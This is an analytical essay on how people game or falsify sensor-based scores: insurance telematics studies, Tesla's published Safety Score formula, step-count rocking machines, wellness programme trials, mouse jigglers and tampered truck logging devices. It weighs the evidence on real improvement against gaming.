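Some drivers also earned a score of zero, the best possible, by leaving the device plugged in for enough days without driving. Jin and Vasserman exclude them and do not discuss their motives. A few may have been ill or away. The insurer could not learn from a parked car's record how its owner would drive the following year.

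Selection, unlike gaming, is useful to the insurer, but most of the programme's value came from safer driving. Jin and Vasserman estimate the total gain to customers and insurers at about $13 per driver per year. If nobody had driven more safely, the gain would have been about $5. The monitoring company would still have attracted safe drivers, mostly at the expense of its competitors.

### Fewer hard brakes, the same mileage

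*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) uses the daily driving records that Jin and Vasserman lacked, but it does not compare claims. Its data come from a large American insurer and cover 135,540 people who asked for a quote in 15 states between 2012 and 2014. About 30 per cent joined the insurer's monitoring programme. The device beeped at every hard brake and stayed in the car for up to 26 weeks. The permanent discount averaged 12 per cent, and nobody could receive a surcharge.

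After six months, drivers braked hard 21 per cent less often per day, but they drove as far as before. Braking improved for about six weeks and the overall score for about eleven, and neither got worse afterwards while the device was in place. Soleymanian and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to brake gently than to give up trips. By the end, drivers under 35 were driving almost a mile a day more, though their scores had risen from among the lowest of any age group to the highest.

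Their figures show how selection can inflate a trend. The average score rose almost six points, from 62.1 in the first week to 67.9 in the last. But more than a third of the drivers had left by then, and they tended to have lower scores. Among those who stayed for all 26 weeks, the average rose four points, from 63.9 to 67.9. About a third of the apparent rise therefore came from lower-scoring drivers leaving. Many left in weeks 11 and 12, just after the insurer had updated their discount, and they could keep a permanent discount based on their driving up to that point.

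Soleymanian and colleagues conclude that customers became better drivers. The data are consistent with that, but hard braking is part of the score, so a drop in it is not independent evidence about crashes. The starting point is also uncertain, because drivers knew in the first week that the device was recording. If they were more careful from the first day, the study understates the change. The records end when the device is removed, so they don't show whether the new habits lasted. Weinberg told UBC News that the results suggested fewer accidents, but the study did not measure accidents.

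The study offers some evidence that money mattered. In states with "no-fault" insurance, where each driver's own insurer pays for injuries, premiums are higher, so a percentage discount is worth more. Scores rose by 5.7 points in those states and 4.6 points elsewhere. But a larger discount should increase both real improvement and gaming, so this comparison can't separate the two. The later version in *Marketing Science*, *Sensor Data and Behavioral Tracking*, is more cautious about cause and says that economic incentives "correlate with" greater improvement.

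Newer trials deal with some of these problems by using a control group. In a talk, *Changing Driver Behavior to Improve Road Safety*, Madden described a trial that Cambridge Mobile Telematics ran with researchers at MIT. Each driver received $50. About 370 drivers got no feedback, and about 325 others spent a month without feedback and then several months with scores, trip maps and leaderboards. Feedback reduced hard brakes per hour by about 15 per cent, and the reduction lasted for the rest of the study. Both groups knew that an app was recording them, so the difference comes from the feedback and not from the feeling of being watched.

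In another trial, with the University of Pennsylvania, 1,700 app users received different kinds of encouragement to put down their phones while driving. Compared with education alone, turning the task into a game reduced phone use by 14 per cent, and a game with prize money reduced it by 25 per cent. These effects continued after the intervention ended. This does not necessarily contradict what Jin and Vasserman found, because the app went on recording after the prizes stopped, whereas the insurer's customers took the device out of the car.

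Neither trial counted crashes. In a third study, of 100,000 drivers, low scorers who opened the app more than 20 times a month reduced their distraction by 20 per cent and their hard braking by 9 per cent, which Madden estimates would cut bodily injury claims by 5.5 per cent. That estimate comes from the company's own scoring model, so it assumes that scores still predict claims as they did before people tried to improve them, and gaming would break that assumption. Selection is also strong in this group, since in the first month the keenest users were distracted for 29 seconds per hour of driving, compared with 101 seconds for people who never opened the app.

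### A wellness programme offered at random

Health behaviour raises the same problem, and researchers have studied it in a randomised experiment. *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?* (Jones, Molitor and Reif, 2020) reports the results of the Illinois Workplace Wellness Study. The researchers designed a wellness programme for a large employer and randomly chose, among nearly 5,000 employees, who could take part and what financial incentives each person would get. More than 56 per cent of eligible employees joined.

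The employees who joined had already spent less on medical care and behaved more healthily in the year before the programme began. Anyone who compared them with non-joiners afterwards would have found that they were healthier and had lower medical costs, and might have credited the programme.

Random assignment avoids this by comparing everyone who could join with everyone who could not, whether or not they joined. Suppose, with invented figures, that the programme does nothing, and that the kind of person who joins spends $400 a month on care while the kind who doesn't spends $600. Comparing joiners with non-joiners would show a saving of $200 a month. But if 56 per cent of people in both groups are the joining kind, average spending is $488 in each group, so comparing the groups shows no saving.

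The Illinois results were close to this pattern. In the first year, Jones and colleagues found no significant effect on medical spending, health behaviour, productivity or employees' own ratings of their health. The study was precise enough to rule out 83 per cent of earlier estimates of the effect on medical spending and absence from work. The programme did persistently increase health screening, so an employer that judged it by screening rates would have thought it a success. It would be unfair to call the increase gaming, though, because screening might prevent some illness many years later.

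Jones and colleagues add that such a programme could save an employer money without improving anyone's health. If it helps the company recruit and keep people whose care costs less, the company's average costs will fall, but the sick employees who go elsewhere will raise costs for somebody else.

### Three hard cases

Applying the definition of gaming means deciding whose risk counts, and over what period. Some ordinary responses to a driving score show why.

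If darkness and tiredness make a driver more likely to crash, she becomes safer by moving a shopping trip from eleven in the evening to six. If night driving looks dangerous mainly because of the other people who do it, she may gain little by joining the rush hour. Insurers' records of when crashes happen cannot show which is true, because they mix the effect of the hour with the effect of who is on the road. She might also make her late trips as a passenger in a friend's car. Her insurer's claims would fall, but if the friend drives worse than she does, the number of crashes on the road would rise.

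Even a real reduction in risk can be bad for the driver. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who argues that families may avoid food stamps and public housing if using them marks a household as high risk in a child-welfare system. Similarly, a driver might stop visiting a sick parent in the evening to protect her discount. If she then makes fewer claims, the change counts as improvement under the causal definition, but few people would want a price to encourage it.

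Taking the bus during the monitored months is harder to classify. The driver cannot crash a car that she leaves at home, so her risk really does fall during those months. But the insurer uses the same months to set her premium for later years. If she goes back to driving once the device comes out, her discount is based on a lower risk than she now presents. Whether the bus rides count as improvement or gaming therefore depends on whether the target is claims during monitoring or claims afterwards.

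Some models build the second view into their definitions. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes one in which real improvement carries over to later rounds and gaming does not. By that standard, much of the safer driving that Jin and Vasserman found would count as gaming, although it prevented real collisions. It seems better to separate whether driving improved from whether the improvement lasted, and to call this improvement real but temporary. That is enough for an insurer that wants fewer crashes this year, but one that wants a forecast has to allow for the likelihood that people will drive less carefully later.

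A driver may learn to coast towards every junction so that she never has to brake hard. To do this well she has to look further ahead, and she reaches the junction more slowly, so the habit probably makes her safer. In her case, rewarding a sign of careful driving probably leads her to drive more carefully. Another driver may lift off the accelerator early out of habit and spend the extra seconds reading a message. The accelerometer records the same smooth deceleration for both drivers. An insurer could find out which kind of coasting is more common by teaching the technique to a random half of its customers and comparing the two halves' claims.

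## Raising a published driving score without driving more safely

Tesla publishes the formula for its driving score, so anyone can calculate how much a change in driving habits would raise the score, even if the change does nothing to prevent a crash.

### A test programme and an insurance premium

Tesla introduced the Safety Score in September 2021 and first used it to decide who could try Full Self-Driving Beta, unfinished software that steered and braked on city streets while the driver supervised. Tesla wrote in its *Form 8-K* (2021), a report to the American financial regulator, that it had begun admitting more drivers on the basis of their scores. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that people with 100 out of 100 would probably come first, "then 99, 98, etc.", according to autoevolution's *Consumer Reports Concludes Safety Score Beta Can Lead to Dangerous Driving*. A one-point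 difference could therefore determine how long applicants waited for the software, for which some had already paid up to $10,000.

*(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 160,000 drivers eventually had access to FSD Beta, though Tesla chose some for reasons other than a high score, such as running an owners' club. Tesla has since opened the software to drivers without high scores, according to InsideEVs' *It's Not Just You*.

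The score also affects insurance premiums. Tesla began selling policies based on it in Texas in October 2021. Tesla now assumes that a new customer has a score of 90, then adjusts the premium each month according to the score for the previous 30 days. The premium also depends on mileage, the car, the address and the level of cover. Tesla's insurance in California does not use the score.

### From braking to a score

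Tesla's *Safety Score* sets out version 3.0, which the company fitted to more than 26.5 billion miles of driving data. The first step forecasts how many collisions the driver would have per million miles without Full Self-Driving switched on. With the weights rounded, the formula is:

predicted collisions = 0.3278 × 1.2590^H × 1.0078^T × 1.0019^F × 1.1810^D × 1.0301^N × 1.0398^S × 1.0110^U

H stands for hard braking, T for aggressive turning, F for following too closely, N for late-night driving, S for speeding and U for driving without a seat belt, all as percentages. D is 1 if the car switched off its self-steering after three warnings to an inattentive driver, and 0 otherwise. The second step turns the forecast into a mark out of 100:

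score = 118.83 − 57.44 × predicted collisions

With every factor at zero, the forecast is 0.328 collisions per million miles, or about one every three million miles, and the score is 100. Each percentage point of hard braking multiplies the forecast by 1.259. If the other factors stay at zero, hard braking of 1 per cent gives a forecast of 0.413 and a score of 95.1, and 2 per cent gives a forecast of 0.520 and a score of 89.0.

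The table shows how many points a driver loses through each factor alone.

| Factor | Level | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hard braking | 2% | 11.0 |
| Forced switch-off of self-steering | Once | 3.4 |
| Speeding | 2% | 1.5 |
| Late-night driving | 2% | 1.2 |
| No seat belt | 2% | 0.4 |
| Aggressive turning | 2% | 0.3 |
| Following too closely | 2% | 0.1 |

Some of these differences are smaller in practice, because drivers can reach much higher percentages on some factors than on others. In version 2.2, Tesla capped hard braking at 5.2 per cent and close following at 63.2 per cent. But even 60 per cent close following lowers the score by only 2.3 points, less than half as much as 1 per cent hard braking does. A driver who wants a higher score should therefore reduce hard braking first.

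Tesla calculates a score for each day and then averages the scores from up to 30 days, giving more weight to days with more miles of manual driving.

### Diluting the hard stops

Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions* defines the hard-braking percentage in version 2.2 as the time the car spends slowing at more than 0.3 g, divided by the time it spends slowing at more than 0.1 g. This definition presumably still applies in version 3.0, since Tesla does not list a change to it among that version's key changes. If so, a driver can lower the percentage either by braking hard less often or by braking gently more often.

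Suppose that on a short commute a driver spends 60 seconds slowing at more than 0.1 g, including 1.2 seconds at more than 0.3 g. Her hard-braking figure is 2 per cent and her score is 89. Before going home, she adds another minute of gentle braking on empty streets. This takes seven stops from 30 mph at 0.15 g, each lasting about nine seconds. Her hard-braking figure falls to 1 per cent and her score rises to 95. The predicted number of collisions falls by a fifth, although she has done just as much hard braking.

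That is only one day's score. To raise her monthly average by six points, she would have to do something similar every day. Most people would find that too tedious for a slightly lower premium, but someone who had paid $10,000 for software and was still waiting to get it might not.

The same fraction can also penalise good driving. Suppose she makes the same hard stops but drives the rest of the trip so smoothly that only 30 seconds count as braking. Her 1.2 seconds of hard braking are now 4 per cent of her braking time, and her score falls to about 72. A driver that smooth usually makes fewer hard stops too, which is probably why the measure can still predict crashes across a whole fleet.

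Tesla has changed the weights several times, and the reward for dilution has grown. The next table applies the published formulas to a driver with no other faults.

| Version | Score at 2% hard braking | Score at 1% | Gain from halving the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2021) | 95.8 | 98.0 | 2.2 |
| 2.1 | 94.4 | 97.4 | 3.0 |
| 2.2 | 88.3 | 94.8 | 6.5 |
| 3.0 | 89.0 | 95.1 | 6.1 |

A heavier weight may well make the forecast more accurate for people who aren't trying to influence it, but it also nearly triples the value of the extra minute of gentle braking.

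### What drivers said they did

Vice's *Tesla Drivers Say They Can Easily Cheat Tesla's Safety Score* describes a YouTuber who, in 2021, circled his neighbourhood, speeding up from stop signs and then "gently, ever so slightly applying the brakes for as long as I can". He said this cancelled out a hard-braking incident. His account and the others below are anecdotes, so they show which methods drivers thought of but not how many people used them.

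Vice's *Tesla Rolls Out Janky Safety Score for Beta Testing Wannabes* quotes another driver, who went around the block a few times before going home. This could earn a lot of points under the original formula, because it counted forward-collision warnings per 1,000 miles. The car gives these warnings when it calculates that the driver is likely to hit something. One warning in a 20-mile day is a rate of 50, which gives a score of 84 if nothing else went wrong. Another 20 miles without incident halve the rate and raise the score to 93. For someone trying to enter the test programme, those miles take only time and electricity. An insurance customer has less reason to drive them, because Tesla also charges more for higher mileage.

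The same driver reported not braking for a cyclist who had crossed against a red light. A quick stop would have lowered the driver's score, but a near miss might not have. Not braking is worse than circling the block because it makes a collision more likely.

Drivers face a similar choice at yellow lights. A car travelling at 45 mph and braking at 0.3 g needs about 70 metres to stop, not counting the driver's reaction time. If the light changes when the car is closer than that, the driver must either brake hard or keep going. Teslarati reports that one owner lost points in October 2021 for braking at a light that changed quickly. Another wrote that they pressed the accelerator to the floor to get through yellow lights and scored 100 two days in a row.

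*Tesla Safety Score* (Loveday, 2021) describes a deliberate test of the score by Brooks Weisblat of the YouTube channel DragTimes. After losing points for stopping behind a car that had braked sharply, he filmed a drive in which he drove too fast, ignored red lights and didn't signal. He lost no points for any of this, only for how he braked, turned and followed other cars.

Consumer Reports tried the system on its own Tesla and kept exceeding the limit for hard braking. Its testers found that avoiding the penalty led them to coast through an intersection or fail to stop fully for a pedestrian, according to Teslarati's *Tesla's Safety Score system could result in unsafe driving*. This is better evidence than a social media post because the testers were professionals who weren't competing for a place in the programme, but it comes from only one team in one car.

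Some owners tried to keep bad trips out of the score. Vice reports that drivers restarted the car's touchscreen computer before the end of a trip, which seemed to erase the data before Tesla received it. One owner recommended leaving the test programme, driving a few miles and rejoining, which seemed to reset the score, so that one careful mile was then enough for 100. Both methods go further than circling the block, which exploits the formula but still gives Tesla an accurate record of a pointless trip.

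### Drivers who became more careful

Many owners may simply have driven better. In CleanTechnica's *I'd Bet Tesla's "Safety Score" Has Increased Safe Driving Significantly* (2021), a Tesla owner with a score of 99 argues that critics mistook owners' jokes for confessions, and that nobody would hit a person to avoid a small deduction. The owner had started scanning the road further ahead and preparing to stop earlier, and expected others to leave larger gaps and perhaps keep the habit. The owner also repeats a second-hand story of somebody running a stop sign to avoid braking, and accepts that this could happen on an empty road.

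The claim about larger gaps is plausible, since leaving more room is an easy way to avoid hard stops. But the direct reward was tiny, because the original formula took only 1.4 points from a driver at the 60 per cent cap for close following. That mattered to someone trying to get from 98 to 100 but would hardly matter to someone who only wanted a cheaper policy.

The owner also believed that any use of the brake pedal lowered the score. By Tesla's definition, light braking does not, and it can raise the score by reducing the share of braking that counts as hard. To avoid braking, a driver with this false belief might leave more space ahead or roll through a stop sign. Publishing a formula therefore does not ensure that drivers will respond to it as written. Participants in Ebrahimi and colleagues' experiment similarly misjudged weights shown on their screens.

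Tesla had a more direct measure of safety. In October 2021 its finance chief, Zachary Kirkhorn, said that about 150,000 cars were using the score and that customers using it were 30 per cent less likely to be in a collision (Mihalascu, 2021, *Tesla Says Safety Score Users Are 30% Less Likely To Crash*). Mihalascu does not report which drivers Tesla compared them with, so selection may explain part of the difference. The customers had also used the score for only a few weeks, while competing for a place in the programme.

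Jin and Vasserman's study is better evidence that scored drivers become safer on average, but the customers in it did not know the discount formula, so they could not have calculated how much a minute of gentle braking would save them. Nobody has published a comparable study of Tesla's drivers. Tesla's score may well have prevented some crashes by making most users more careful, while making a few more dangerous at yellow lights.

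### What Tesla changed

Tesla has mostly explained new versions of its driving score by citing greater accuracy and more data. Electrek described version 2.0 as an attempt to make the score fairer. Several of the changes affect the methods drivers had described for raising their scores, whether or not Tesla intended this.

Version 2.0 no longer counts braking while the car detects a yellow light, provided the car has a recent enough computer, according to the rules reproduced in Tesmanian's *Tesla Is Launching Safety Score 2.0 to Make the Score More Accurate*. Drivers of those cars have less reason to speed through yellow lights. The exemption fails if the camera misses the light, which Tesla warns can happen in bad weather, in low light or when something blocks the view. The exemption also covers a driver who brakes late because of a text message, which makes the braking measure slightly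 worse at detecting inattention. No version deducts points for running a red light or a stop sign.

The original score did not measure speeding. Drive Tesla Canada reports that version 2.0 added time spent above 85 mph and driving unbuckled. Version 2.2 extended the speeding measure to include driving 20 per cent faster than the car in front, if that car is within 100 metres and moving at more than 25 mph. This penalises some people who speed through traffic below 85 mph, but someone doing 60 mph on an empty street with a 30 mph limit still loses nothing for speed.

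Tesla counted forward-collision warnings in the score up to version 2.1 but not in versions 2.2 and 3.0, and gives no reason for the change. Drivers can no longer lower their rate of warnings by adding miles, and they no longer lose points for false alarms, which the CleanTechnica owner had complained about. But the change also removed a possible penalty for failing to brake. In 2021, a driver who kept going towards a cyclist risked a penalty for the warning, while a driver who does so under version 3.0 avoids the hard-braking penalty and loses no points unless another factor applies.

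Tesla also changed how it counts miles driven with Autosteer, its lane-keeping system. The original version included those miles when calculating the rate of warnings and averaging the daily scores, so a long motorway trip on Autosteer could reduce the effect of a warning from a drive into town. Version 2.1 excluded them from both calculations. But in version 3.0, a driver can raise the score used for the premium by letting the car drive itself, because Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) for Insurance* gives miles on that system a score of 100.

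Drivers can still dilute their hard braking with gentle braking. Version 1.2 counted braking events instead of measuring their duration, according to Tesmanian's *Tesla Releases Safety Score Beta Version 1.2*. One long, gentle stop could therefore no longer outweigh several short, hard ones, though a driver might still have lowered the share of hard braking events by tapping the brakes repeatedly. Version 2.0 went back to measuring the share of braking time spent braking hard, and versions 2.1 and 2.2 kept that measure.

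The original version of the score ignored hard braking for three seconds after the driver switched off Autosteer, and version 1.2 extended this to five. The allowance makes sense if the software has left the driver in a difficult position, but it also lets a driver approach a busy junction on Autosteer, take over, and brake as hard as necessary within five seconds without losing points.

Losing the phone signal does not help the driver, because the car sends its records when it reconnects. Tesla's insurance arm treats a car that sends no data for 60 consecutive days as unconnected. That rule would catch a driver who cut the connection for two months, but not one who erased a single bad trip by restarting the car's computer, if that still works.

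## Giving the sensor a false signal

Falsification means raising a score by giving the sensor a signal that does not come from the behaviour the payer wants to measure, as when a motor swings a phone and the phone counts the swings as steps. Tesla owners who circled the block to raise their scores were gaming the system but not falsifying, because they really drove those miles. The same is true of an employee who raises a usage count by sending an AI tool needless prompts, since the employee really sent them.

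Tesla could stop rewarding extra gentle braking by rewriting its formula. But an insurer that receives 10,000 steps generated by a motor has to compare the reading with other data, because changing the formula would not help.

### What a payer takes on trust

A payer who rewards a sensor reading relies on a chain of assumptions, and people can break the chain at any link.

| Link | What the payer assumes | A false signal |
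|---|---|---|
| Motion | The movement came from walking or working | A machine rocks a phone |
| Identity | The customer was wearing or carrying the device | A dog wears the tracker |
| Location | The customer went to a place and stayed to do something there | A member swipes into a gym and leaves |
| Record | The number received is the number the device measured | Somebody types in steps or edits a driving log |

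A check against one way of faking the signal leaves others open. A heart-rate reading can expose a phone attached to a motor, because the motor has no pulse. It is much less useful against a parent who straps a watch to a child on a trampoline, because the child's pulse and movement are both real.

### Machines that walk

A step counter's software counts repeated peaks in acceleration at roughly walking pace as steps, so anything that moves the device with a similar rhythm can add steps. Fortune (2016) repeated reports of people attaching trackers to hamster wheels, power tools and ceiling fans to win fitness contests at work. Readers added that their trackers counted steps when they rode a horse or played the piano, so a false count does not always mean someone cheated.

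Sixth Tone's *The Gadget That Boosts Your Step Count While You Nap* describes pendulum-like devices, sold in China for 20 to 60 yuan ($3 to $9), that swing a phone to record 6,000 to 7,000 steps an hour. One leading seller had made more than 25,000 sales in 30 days, but buyers had many motives, so this is weak evidence of how many people cheat insurers. Some wanted to top the daily step ranking among their friends on WeChat, a messaging app, and use the winner's cover photo to promote a favourite actress. Some were students at a university that had announced a requirement of 10,000 steps a day. Others wanted the coffee and fried-chicken coupons that financial apps gave for walking.

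Boing Boing's *Cheap phone rocker for boosting your daily step count* (2019) connects the machines with cheaper health insurance, but its only evidence is one sentence by the writer Matthew Brennan. Insurers' own documents are better evidence that step counts could lower premiums. Ping Life's *e 生 RUN 活动规则说明*, the rules of a points scheme for a medical policy, gives customers 3 points for each day with at least 5,000 steps. The year's points reduce the renewal premium.

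| Points in the policy year | Discount |
|---|---|
| 0–999 | None |
| 1,000–2,999 | 5% |
| 3,000–3,599 | 10% |
| 3,600–3,999 | 15% |
| 4,000 or more | 20% |

A rocking machine can produce a day's 5,000 steps in 43 to 50 minutes. But doing this every day for a year earns only 1,095 points, so steps alone bring a 5 per cent discount. Ping An Life's example premium is 1,020 yuan, so the discount saves 51 yuan, about the price of a machine. False steps are worth more to a customer who also collects points for medical check-ups, questionnaires and reading health articles. Someone with 2,905 points from those tasks could use the machine to reach 4,000, raising the discount from 5 to 20 per cent and saving another 153 yuan.

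The rules let Ping An Life cancel the benefits of anyone who fakes steps. The penalty is mild, because a customer who gets caught loses little more than the discount. If a machine costs 40 yuan and would save its owner 153, cheating pays on average in the first year unless the chance of getting caught is above 74 per cent. If it would save only 51 yuan, cheating loses money on average once that chance is above 22 per cent. These sums leave out conscience and inconvenience, which may well deter more people than the risk of losing money.

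Insurers have also tried to make steps harder to fake. According to *平安金管家*, the Apple App Store listing for Ping An's main app, the app reads heart-rate data to prevent cheating in its running programme. *附加健康分保费调整条款 2021 版 B 款（互联网）* (2021), a policy clause from ZhongAn, another Chinese insurer, offers up to 25 per cent off for a high health score, but customers may need a device the insurer chooses to earn some of the points. Ping An evidently expected people to fake their steps, but neither document gives the number who did.

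In the small model of gaming, each further point takes more effort than the last. With a rocking machine, nearly all the expense and effort come at the start, and each further step is as easy as the one before. People who respond only to money will fake nothing until the reward covers the price of the machine and makes up for the risk, and then they will fake as many steps as the scheme will pay for. So a payer who doubles a small reward and sees no faking can't assume that doubling it again will be equally safe.

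### Somebody else's steps

Some people have their tracker record the movement of a child or a pet instead of their own. In *Enjoying rewards you didn't earn?*, an appeal to members of its Vitality scheme, Discovery complains of people who strap a tracker to a child's wrist at a trampoline park or to a dog's collar. It also mentions members who lie in bed waving an arm until they reach 10,000 steps. According to Fortune, a dog can log 13,000 to 30,000 steps a day, which would be enough to earn the maximum daily points under Vitality's British rules.

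The same trick could work on a car insurer's phone app. A reckless driver could in principle let a careful spouse carry the phone on most trips. The app would record the spouse's driving accurately but attribute it to the reckless driver.

Very high step counts attract suspicion but are poor evidence of a swap. CIO's *7 common pitfalls of corporate wellness programs* describes a contest at Indiana University Health, an American hospital group, in which employees who logged at least 10,000 steps a day on a Fitbit could enter a draw for free trips to Chicago and the Caribbean. Some recorded more than 40,000 in a day, and colleagues quickly accused them of cheating. CIO mentions no investigation. Forty thousand steps takes more than six hours of brisk walking, which is unlikely for an office worker but possible for someone who ran a marathon that day.

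The totals were also far higher than the draw required. A careful cheat would have stopped soon after 10,000, a total that a long walk could explain. An organiser who investigates only extreme totals will therefore find enthusiasts, faulty devices and careless cheats, but miss the careful ones.

### A quick visit to the gym

Vitality gave South African members 100 points for a gym visit, according to SowetanLIVE's *Discovery Vitality to monitor your sessions at gym* (2019), and some members swiped in, bought a smoothie and left. The card reader at the door correctly recorded that they had arrived, but the inference that they had exercised was false.

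Vitality's chief executive, Dinesh Govender, welcomed one gym chain's introduction of a second swipe on the way out at some of its clubs. The two swipes show how long a member stayed, which exposes someone who leaves at once but not someone who spends 40 minutes in the café. The check can still be useful, because a long wait is a nuisance and probably puts many people off pretending to exercise.

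Satellite positioning has a different weakness, which is that the payer receives coordinates from the scored person's own phone, where other software can replace them with false ones. To confirm a gym visit, the payer then needs independent evidence, such as a record from a card reader that the gym controls.

### Numbers typed in by hand

The easiest record to falsify is one that people enter themselves. In spring 2015, 18,112 employees took part in a Danish campaign called Tæl Skridt ("count steps"). Teams whose members reached 10,000 steps on at least 11 of 21 days entered a lottery with a first prize of 50,000 kroner. Each participant, or the team's captain, typed the daily total into a website. In *Steps, Choices and Moral Accounting*, Gorm and Shklovski report what happened in one department, where 17 of the 28 people took part. Gorm spent 12 working days there.

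At first, participants jumped up and down or shook their devices to find out what counted as a step. They also learned to use the website's converter, which turned other exercise into steps. One woman found that a swim of about 55 minutes counted as 10,577 steps, more than a day's goal. Gorm and Shklovski noticed that some totals on the website were suspiciously round, such as 7,000, 8,500 and 9,300.

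People may round numbers out of laziness, and none of these three totals reached the 10,000 needed for the goal, though they could still have raised a participant's average in the competition with colleagues. Other participants lowered their totals. One man left out some of the activity on his counter because the number seemed too high to be fair. Colleagues could see each other's totals and often asked how somebody had reached 20,000, which made a large false total awkward to defend. An insurer can't rely on this embarrassment because its customers never meet.

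*Finding the Right Fit*, a 2017 study of paid tracking, describes no cheating, though it is sometimes easy to mistake for evidence of it. Chung, Gorm and colleagues surveyed 536 employees and 45 people who ran wellness programmes, and interviewed some of them. Most respondents worked for one technology company, where staff could type in their own data and exchange points for company merchandise. One employee took part only for the money and looked forward to going "back to being my lazy self" afterwards, which suggests real but temporary exercise.

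The people who ran the programmes might not have noticed false steps. They most often measured how many employees took part, and someone who invented their step total still counted as a participant.

Vitality took a stricter view, announcing new points rules to reduce "gaming and abuse" through unverified activity in a message to South African members quoted by TechCentral. It stopped accepting data from Strava, a popular exercise app, partly because Strava also passed on activity that users had reported themselves. Honest Fitbit owners could no longer earn heart-rate points with their trackers, and many complained. Vitality's then chief executive, Shrey Viranna, told htxt.africa that the reason was different in their case: Fitbit sent heart-rate data in a summarised form from which Vitality could not calculate the average for a workout.

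### An audit of paid walkers

The best figures on false step counts come from a randomised trial in Coimbatore, in southern India. Aggarwal, Dizon-Ross and Zucker paid people in mobile-phone credit for walking, and the payments raised the average by 1,266 steps a day, or about 13 minutes of brisk walking. The government of Tamil Nadu was a partner in the trial, which was part of a search for ways to help people with diabetes.

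The researchers could catch two kinds of falsification. Participants wore a pedometer but reported their own steps, and were paid according to those reports. The researchers later compared the reports with the pedometer's memory and suspended anyone who had wrongly claimed to reach 10,000 steps on more than a quarter of the days in a 28-day period. They also audited about 1,000 participants at random to find people who had lent their pedometer to somebody else.

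The researchers suspended 100 of the 2,404 people in the paid groups, or 4.2 per cent, and expelled one. In the random audit, they found three people who had shared a pedometer, about 0.4 per cent of the paid participants they audited.

Even the 4.2 per cent probably overstates deliberate lying. A separate group of 203 people wore pedometers and reported their steps but earned nothing for walking more. They wrongly claimed to have reached 10,000 steps on 4.9 per cent of days. The paid groups' rate was only 0.8 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People usually reported before midnight and had to guess the rest of the day's walking, so many false claims were probably mistakes. The paid participants were more accurate overall. Their reports were well above or below the pedometer's count on about 19 per cent of days, compared with 27 per cent for the unpaid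 group.

An employer with only the suspension figure would have concluded that one worker in 24 had cheated. The unpaid group shows how misleading that figure could be. The error matters more when the penalty is dismissal rather than a week without phone credit.

The audit checked for sharing, so it could have missed somebody who sat at home shaking the pedometer. Blood tests are a rough check on this, because shaking a pedometer doesn't lower blood sugar. At the end of the trial, the paid participants' blood sugar was about 6 milligrams per decilitre lower than the average of 194 among people who had no programme. That is consistent with real walking, but the difference is barely distinguishable from chance, and a test that reflects blood sugar over several months showed no clear change.

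The low rates of cheating may not carry over to other schemes. These participants had a health reason to walk, the sums were small, and the researchers were checking. An insurer with larger discounts and no audit could see much more of it.

### Pretending to type

Software that counts active minutes treats a moving cursor as a sign that the employee is working. Suppose an employee works at the keyboard for six hours of an eight-hour shift and does laundry for the other two. The software records activity for 75 per cent of the shift. If the employee uses a "mouse jiggler", a device or program that keeps the cursor moving, during those two hours, the software records 100 per cent.

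*Mouse shakers, power naps*, an AFP report published in The Star, found jigglers on sale for as little as $11. It also describes cheaper methods, each suited to a different sensor. Starting a slideshow keeps the screen awake, which gets past software that checks only whether the computer has gone to sleep. Holding down a key creates a stream of keyboard input. One person had taped a mouse to an oscillating fan.

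In May 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo dismissed more than a dozen employees after investigating what it called, in disclosures to financial regulators, "simulation of keyboard activity". News reports generally connected the case with mouse jigglers, but ITPro's *Wells Fargo firing staff for using 'mouse jiggler' tools raises questions* presents this as a belief, and the bank's wording refers to keyboards. It was also unclear whether the employees were at home or in the office. The case shows that a large employer treats faked activity as grounds for dismissal, but not how the employees faked it or how many others did the same.

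Employers can respond by measuring more. The Star reports that a marketing company in Florida took screenshots of employees' computers every ten minutes. A screenshot would show a page full of one letter. A mouse jiggler may also fail against keystroke tracking or facial recognition, according to an article summarised in 2022 by SHRM, an association for human-resources managers. Each extra sensor makes it harder to fake activity, but it also collects more data about honest employees.

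False activity sometimes makes the score more accurate. An employee who spends an hour on the phone to a client, or reading a printed contract, produces no keyboard or mouse input, so the software counts the hour as idle. If she turns on a mouse jiggler during the call, the software records movement she didn't make but correctly counts her as working. The employer could reduce the temptation to do this by counting calls and finished work, but those are harder to measure than cursor movement.

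More monitoring may also worsen behaviour that the sensors miss. The Star cites a survey in the *Harvard Business Review* in which monitored employees were more likely to take unapproved breaks, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. The survey alone doesn't show that monitoring caused this, since employers may be quicker to monitor workers they already distrust.

### Edited driving hours

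American law limits how long a lorry driver may work before resting, because tired drivers are more likely to crash. Most drivers must use an electronic logging device, which connects to the engine and records when the truck is moving. Many earn by the mile, so an extra hour of driving is worth money to them and to the company whose freight they carry. Recording that hour as rest hides it from an inspector.

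In November 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration removed 133 models of logging device from its official register, according to *Cracking down on fraud* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that this was the most the agency had ever removed at one time. FleetOwner's *FMCSA removes 121 electronic logging devices from registered ELD list* (2026) gives a lower count for the same action. Neither number measures tampering by drivers, because a regulator can remove a device for failing to meet the rules, and some owners of a removed device will have kept honest logs.

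Removing a device model may not remove the weakness. Wilkens (2026) reports in *Uncovering the ELD Software Security Gaps* that researchers at an American freight association found dozens of registered devices may run on the same underlying software. If that software lets someone rewrite a log, a company whose device is removed can buy another with the same fault.

A trucking company chooses its own logging device from the register, and a dishonest company has reason to prefer a device whose records are easy to edit. The regulator therefore depends on records that the driver, the employer and the supplier may all want to change. An insurer, by contrast, chooses the app itself and has good reason to want accurate data.

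The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of inspectors and industry members, found that companies cited for tampering have a 56 per cent higher crash rate, according to FleetOwner's *ATA unveils roadmap to strengthen ELD integrity and combat fraud* (2026). FleetOwner's *CVSA study links ELD tampering to higher crash rates and OOS violations* (2026) explains that the alliance compared findings from roadside inspections in 2026 with two years of crash records.

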